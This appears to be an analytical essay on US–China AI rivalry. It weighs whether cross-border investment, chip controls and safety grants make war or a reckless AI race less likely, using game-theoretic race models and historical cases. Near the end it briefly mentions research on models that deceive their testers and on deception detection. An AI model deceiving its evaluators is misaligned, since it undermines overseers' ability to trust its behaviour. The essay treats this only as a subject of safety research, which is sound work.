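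None of this required new economic ties in AI. Bessent said the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said the United States doesn't want to decouple from China, only to "de-risk". The two governments are cutting trade in the goods that matter most to their rivalry. So far the new boards have concentrated on rebuilding trade in farm products and consumer goods, which matter least to the rivalry and where a deal is easier.

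### Whether a shareholding restrains anyone

Soybean trade benefits both countries, and both lose if it stops. But if the Chinese government froze an American fund's $500 million stake in Moonshot during a crisis, or the fund were forced to sell, the fund would bear almost all of the loss. This is the case in the bargaining example where only A would lose. The stake reduces the risk of war somewhat, but it also gives China a better bargaining position. Cross-ownership would restrain both governments only if Chinese investors had similar amounts at risk in America, and their investment there has been shrinking.

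Governments do seize such assets. During the First World War, the US government seized the American business of the German drug company Bayer, which it auctioned in December 1918. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves, and in 2023 Russia took control of the local businesses of Danone and Carlsberg. Russia's leaders may not have expected the freeze, in which case the reserves could not have deterred them. Still, holding reserves abroad worth 600 times the Moonshot stake did not prevent the war, and freezing them did not end it.

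American stakes in Chinese AI developers are small compared with US–China trade. The two countries traded $415 billion of goods in 2025, or about $1.1 billion a day, so the Moonshot stake equals less than half a day of trade. Chinese AI deals that included American investors raised $40.2 billion between 2015 and 2021. If Americans supplied half of that money, their share would equal about 18 days of trade at the 2025 rate.

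That comparison exaggerates the difference, because buyers and sellers who lost each other would find substitutes. If a complete break destroyed only a tenth of the trade's value, or $41.5 billion a year, the Moonshot stake would equal about four days of losses and the older investments about half a year. Those sums are noticeable to the investors, but not to governments considering a war. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion. The older AI investments equal 0.2 percent of that.

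The evidence that capital promotes peace comes mostly from kinds of capital other than investment in AI developers. Gartzke and colleagues emphasise that investors quickly withdraw money when political risk rises, which makes instability expensive for everyone who borrows. A venture fund can't leave quickly, since it may need years to find a buyer for private shares. Shares listed in Hong Kong are easier to sell, but selling them takes no money out of the company. Large flows of loans, bonds and direct investment are better suited to signalling. But American direct investment in China has weakened in technology and finance, according to the Asia Global Institute (2026).

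Investors might also restrain their government by lobbying it. An American pension fund with a lot of money in China would have reason to oppose a confrontation. But this restraint could backfire. Gartzke and colleagues cite Paul Papayoanou's argument that economic ties can make a country slower to stand up to a rival that wants to change the existing order. If American investors had so much to lose that China doubted America would defend Taiwan, their stakes would make an attack more likely. AI stakes are probably too small now to have either effect.

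### Taiwan's chip factories

The Chinese government claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force. The issue remained unresolved after the Washington summit, according to Open Magazine's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Taiwan is also where economic ties in AI could most affect whether there is a war, because TSMC's factories are there.

Some people think the chip industry protects Taiwan, an idea known as the "silicon shield". An invasion would probably stop the factories even if no bomb hit them, because they need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and constant help from foreign engineers. China would lose chips it needs for phones, cars and servers. The United States and its allies would lose even more, which gives them a reason to defend the island. On this view, selling China more Taiwanese-made chips gives it more reason not to invade.

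Chip controls could weaken this restraint. In November 2024 the US government told TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, and Nvidia's halt in November 2026 cut off the H200, which TSMC also makes. If China can't buy the best chips, it loses little when TSMC's factories stop. The United States would lose its supply of new chips, while Huawei could keep making its own. Someone in Beijing who saw AI as a strict race might conclude that a blockade of Taiwan would help China catch up.

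In money terms, however, AI chips are a small part of what would deter China. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cost China 16.7 percent of its GDP in the first year. Huang's figure of $50 billion for the whole Chinese AI market is about a quarter of one percent of GDP. Even if it had no AI chips to lose, China would lose the other chips it gets from Taiwan, which export controls mostly don't restrict, and much of its foreign trade, and it would risk fighting a nuclear power. The Chinese leadership also wants Taiwan for political reasons much older than TSMC, so it might attack regardless of the chips, or hold back for purely military reasons.

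The answer depends on how much advanced AI will be worth. If it spreads slowly through the economy, as Jeffrey Ding expects, the controls hardly change what China would lose by attacking. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the others, the chips are worth far more than their price. In that case, the controls would remove one of China's reasons to leave the factories alone, and they might add a reason to halt their production. People who support chip controls because they expect AI to give one country a decisive advantage therefore have the most reason to worry about this side effect.

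Making chips outside Taiwan could reduce the danger. TSMC has committed $165 billion to factories and research in Arizona, where a blockade of Taiwan couldn't stop production. Moving production would reduce what China could gain by attacking the island, but also what the United States would lose by not defending it.

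## Whether a stake in a rival's success makes a race safer

American shares in Chinese AI developers are too small to keep the two governments from war, but they might make a race less reckless. A developer that expects to share in its rival's success has less reason to try to beat it by cutting corners. The standard model of this is a short one from 2013, written with AI in mind before any company was close to building the systems it describes.

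### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

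A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much less the team values a rival's safe success than its own. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if it is 1, the team thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's, except that each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If both teams choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. Now let one of them lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

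- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* × *e*, so it expects to gain *s* × *e* × ε/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work. That costs it ε/2.

Neither team wants to change its safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

*s* = μ / (2*e*),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A wide range makes the teams' capabilities likely to be far apart, so a small cut in safety seldom changes who wins. A narrow range makes for a close race, in which a small cut often does.

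| Situation | Range μ | Enmity *e* | Safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared stake | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| Shared gains reduce enmity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 17% |
| Funding also tightens the race, and enmity falls less | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

A stake therefore helps only if it reduces enmity by a larger percentage than it narrows the range. In the last row, enmity falls by 10 percent and the range by 40 percent, so the stake makes a disaster more likely.

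Funding can also add a competitor. With *n* teams, safety is μ/(*en*), so a third equal team would lower it from 0.50 to 0.33 in the first row. Enmity would have to fall by a third to return safety to 0.50.

The range is an awkward stand-in for funding, because Armstrong and colleagues think the technology itself largely determines it. The version of their model in which everyone knows everyone's capability shows the effect of money more directly. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability and *s* its safety level. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it would rather lose if (1 − *e*)*s* is at least *s* − Δ. The leader can therefore keep its safety level as high as Δ/*e*, again capped at 1, without being overtaken.

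With a lead of 0.5 and enmity of 0.8, safety is about 0.63. If an American stake in the Chinese follower reduces the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.7, safety falls to 0.57. If a Chinese fund instead buys shares in the American leader, and the lead grows to 0.55 while enmity falls to 0.7, safety rises to 0.79. In this version, a stake in the leader is safer than a stake in the follower.

### How large a stake would have to be

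Suppose each team owns a share τ of whatever the other wins, and both care only about money. The winner keeps 1 − τ and the loser gets τ. Enmity, measured against what the winner keeps, is then

*e* = (1 − 2τ) / (1 − τ).

Each team would have to own 29 percent of the other's winnings to bring enmity down from 1 to 0.6. If each owned 1 percent, enmity would be 0.99 and safety would rise from 0.500 to 0.505. The fund's stake in Moonshot would have even less effect, because American investors would gain a little if Moonshot won, but Moonshot would gain nothing if an American company won.

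Teams can also share the prize without owning each other. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to the same model: whoever wins gives a share τ of the profits to good causes. If the teams think such a donation is *d* times as bad as a disaster, the pledge multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*).

When *d* is 0.3, a pledge of half the profits reduces enmity from 1 to 0.59 and raises safety from 0.50 to 0.85. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that the pledge take effect only once every competitor has signed, so nobody loses by signing early. But a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts, which would make the pledge unenforceable.

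### What common owners do

Economists have studied shared stakes mainly through common ownership, in which the same investors hold shares in rival companies. An investor with equal holdings in two airlines gains little when one wins passengers by undercutting the other. In 2018 José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu estimated that common ownership had raised American air fares by 3 to 7 percent. Other economists reworked the data and traced the pattern to the airlines' market shares instead of their owners. It is also unclear how an index fund would get an airline to raise its fares, since index funds rarely have any say over fares.

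Venture investors have more influence because they sit on boards and decide whether to fund the next round. In a 2023 study of drug start-ups, Xuelin Li, Tong Liu and Lucian Taylor found that venture firms with stakes in competing start-ups held back projects at the lagging ones, gave those start-ups less money or redirected their research. This is close to what would make a race safer in the race model, because the follower gives up instead of cutting corners.

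An investor who owned large parts of both Moonshot and a leading American AI developer would have reason to hold Moonshot back. That might make the race safer, but it would also give Beijing a good reason to keep such an investor out. A fund that owned one percent of Moonshot couldn't hold it back.

Some American developers already own parts of each other. Court filings in early 2025 showed that Google held about 14 percent of Anthropic, a stake 14 times as large as the one proposed in Moonshot. If Google cared only about money, and the two companies' prizes were equal, owning 14 percent would cut its enmity towards Anthropic from 1 to 0.86. The stake didn't end the competition, and both companies have kept releasing competing models at a rapid pace. This is weak evidence about the stake's effect, though, because Google might have raced even harder without it.

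### From investors to governments

If Moonshot became worth $1 trillion and the fund still owned one percent, its stake would be worth $10 billion. That would be a very large return for the pension funds behind it, but only about 0.03 percent of American GDP, and the US Treasury would collect only a fraction of the $10 billion in tax. A president seems unlikely to accept a Chinese lead in AI for that amount.

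Governments may also want security, which shares can't provide. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry. Someone who believes in the race subtracts this same fraction of *b* when judging the Moonshot deal. By this measure, a country that pauses for safety while its rival continues becomes less secure, whatever its pension funds earn. The formula probably overstates the case for racing because it leaves out the chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster for both countries. Still, it shows why profits alone may not change a government's aims.

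Governments could hold the shares themselves. The US government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, so the idea is less strange than it used to be. But to reach the 29 percent in the example, Washington and Beijing would have to exchange more than a quarter of what each expects to gain from AI. That would amount to a treaty on sharing the benefits, and no court could make the winner honour it.

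A company's stake in a rival can still matter where companies decide how carefully to build AI, as they mostly do now. Such stakes would matter less if governments took over the most advanced projects, which is also when the Cold War framing would fit best.

### What later models dispute

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of two teams learns its own capability, or both teams'. This matters for investment because shareholders learn about the companies they invest in. If a stake cut enmity to 0.6 but also made both teams' capabilities public, the chance of disaster would be 48 percent, so the new information would undo nearly all the benefit of lower enmity.

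That result depends on the better-scoring team always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply the model to two states and add luck. Let *f* be the chance that a state's capability, once luck is counted, still falls between 0 and μ. When neither side knows its capability, safety becomes

*s* = μ / (2*e* × *f*).

Without luck, *f* is 1, which gives the original formula. The more luck matters, the smaller *f* becomes and the more safety each state chooses, because cutting corners does less to improve its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads nearly always decide the race. States that discover they are far apart in capability have less reason to cut corners, and this usually outweighs the danger from states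 that discover they are close.

In these models each side chooses its level of safety only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two companies change speed at any time, while a safe limit on capability rises steadily. Both companies race if the danger above the limit is low, but they can hold back without outside enforcement if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. If companies can hide their AI models, restraint is harder, because one company can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

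An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), finds a weaker case for openness. In its model, stopping is permanent and each company thinks its rival might never stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster. When trust is moderate, somewhat quicker detection of a rival's decision to stop can make things worse, because each company waits to see the other stop first. Very quick detection makes stopping attractive again.

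An investor could learn how strong a rival is and still not notice in time that it has sped up, because shareholders receive accounts only once a year. A board member might notice in time, but has a duty to keep the company's secrets.

Researchers also disagree about whether a smaller gap between leader and follower makes a race more dangerous. In the original model it always does, which counts against funding Moonshot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds an exception if the rivals are very hostile and the follower is fairly close. The follower will then gamble on risky technology to get ahead, and the danger falls once it has caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly reports that people who had fallen behind in a race game chose the unsafe option more often. So the best safety argument for letting China catch up applies when hostility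 is greatest, which is when Americans are least likely to accept it.

Money may pay for safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) argue in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few competitors, it also makes disaster less likely because the companies can do more safety work, but past a certain number of competitors it makes disaster more likely. In a race that crowded, companies continue even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that they continue because a disaster caused by a rival would hurt them anyway, so they may as well try to win.

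Large shared gains could make a race safer by weakening the incentive to arrive early. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that would face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario and not an estimate. The laboratories race mostly because arriving early improves their chance of a commercial prize. If that incentive were half as strong, the critical period of development would last 29 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent. But a one percent stake in one competitor would barely weaken the incentive.

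### Paying for safety alone

A grant for safety research can make the race safer without reducing enmity. Suppose a new method lets both teams in the race model get *k* times as much safety for the same loss of speed. The same derivation then gives a safety level of *k*μ/(2*e*). With *k* at 1.2, and μ and *e* at 1, safety rises from 0.50 to 0.60 with enmity unchanged. If only one team has the method, however, it can keep its old level of safety and go faster, which is a good reason to publish the method.

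Developers may respond to better safety research by moving faster, which would cancel some of the benefit. In Gan's model, making safety research a quarter more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the laboratories kept the same pace. Instead, they put more computing power into capability research, and the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across this and the larger improvements Gan tried, this response cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that it can sometimes cancel the whole benefit or even increase the risk.

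### Paying Soviet weapons scientists

The best-known case of Americans paying to make a former enemy safer began in November 1991, as the Soviet Union was collapsing. Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its budget on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. By 2013 the programme had helped deactivate more than 7,600 strategic nuclear warheads. Arms treaties already required Russia to retire many of them, so American money probably made the work faster and safer more often than it determined whether the work happened.

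Another worry was that Iran or North Korea might hire weapons scientists, many of whom were no longer paid regularly. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in Moscow in 1994. It funded civilian projects and paid wages directly into the scientists' bank accounts so that institute directors could not take the money.

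Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber later surveyed 602 Russian scientists. About a fifth said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea or Iran, and those who had received Western grants were less likely to say so. The survey recorded intentions, and scientists who win grants may differ from those who don't.

A private programme provides better evidence that small sums can matter. In the early 1990s, the financier George Soros gave $500 each to more than 28,000 Soviet scientists. The economist Ina Ganguli compared scientists near the eligibility cut-off and found that the grants more than doubled publications and kept people in science. In the terms used for venture capital, *r* was near zero because hardly anyone else was funding them.

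The Government Accountability Office found serious weaknesses in a related programme run by the US Energy Department. In 1999 it reported that some recipients were still working on Russian weapons, and that only 37 percent of the money had reached institutes in the former Soviet Union. In 2008 it found that more than half of the scientists paid under the projects it reviewed had never claimed any weapons experience. Even a grant that reached its intended recipient could help keep a weapons institute open. The programme's defenders could answer that if an institute had closed, its staff would have looked for work abroad.

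Russia announced in 2010 that it would leave the Moscow centre, and it let the main Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse in 2013. By then it had more money and was less willing to show Americans its weapons sites.

China today resembles the Russia of 2013 much more than the Russia of 1992, because its AI researchers are well paid and its government is a confident rival. The American programme also paid for results that inspectors could count, such as a missile cut into pieces, and AI safety offers few of those. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear-safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. It found that simple safety ideas are fairly easy to pass on, but complex ones need close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing how its own systems work. Exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations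 of Chinese spying.

### Safety research in China now

Chinese universities, companies and state laboratories already work on AI safety, mostly with Chinese money. In February 2025 several of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents China in dealings with foreign AI safety institutes. Nobody seems to have published a total for foreign grants for this work, but the most visible Western support pays for meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the Californian non-profit FAR.AI helped to organise, have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. At the first meeting, the scientists called on developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

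An American foundation that wanted to pay for laboratory work in China would face legal obstacles in both countries. Since 2017 Chinese law has required foreign non-profits to register an office with the police or work through an approved Chinese partner. American export rules generally don't restrict published research, but private technical help can require a licence.

Additionality is probably higher here than for shares in Moonshot, since a study of how models deceive their testers may earn nobody anything.

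### When safety work adds capability

If a developer with no interest in safety would pay for the same work, the grant probably makes models more capable, and somebody else would probably have funded the work.

Training models on human judgements of their answers fails this test because it made models much easier to sell as well as better behaved. Safety researchers helped to develop the method to make AI follow people's wishes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

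Tests for dangerous abilities, methods for detecting deception and plans for responding to accidents add much less. But a test can still help a careless developer, who might use a list of tasks a model fails to decide what to train next.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe an argument used by people who favour racing: researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by studying powerful AI, and the models will soon do much of the safety research. If so, a grant for safety research would have to support frontier development. The first claim is weaker for China than it looks, because a university in Beijing can study Kimi K3 without paying anyone to build a new model. The second is more worrying, because a system that can do research on AI safety can probably do research on AI in general.

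### Which conditions a funder can check

| Condition on the grant | Can the funder check it? |
|---|---|
| The researchers publish their results and code | Yes |
| Wages go to named people | Mostly, if the funder pays them directly |
| Computing power goes only to the agreed project | Mostly, if the funder rents it and sees the records |
| The same people do no military work | Only in part, and hardly at all after the grant ends |
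| The university doesn't move its own money to other AI work | Hardly |
| Nobody uses the published method in a weapon | No |

No one can enforce the last two conditions, so a funder should support only work that would still be worthwhile if the recipient broke them. That might include a public test for whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it would exclude a private method for making drones obey orders more reliably.

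Suppose a foundation pays for a Beijing university team to use 100 H100s in a foreign data centre for a year. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.8 million. Even if the team broke its promise and used every hour to train a model, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^24 operations. That is less than half of what DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024 and about a hundredth of the 10^26 figure in China's draft export rules. The foundation could also stop the work at any time by ending the rental.
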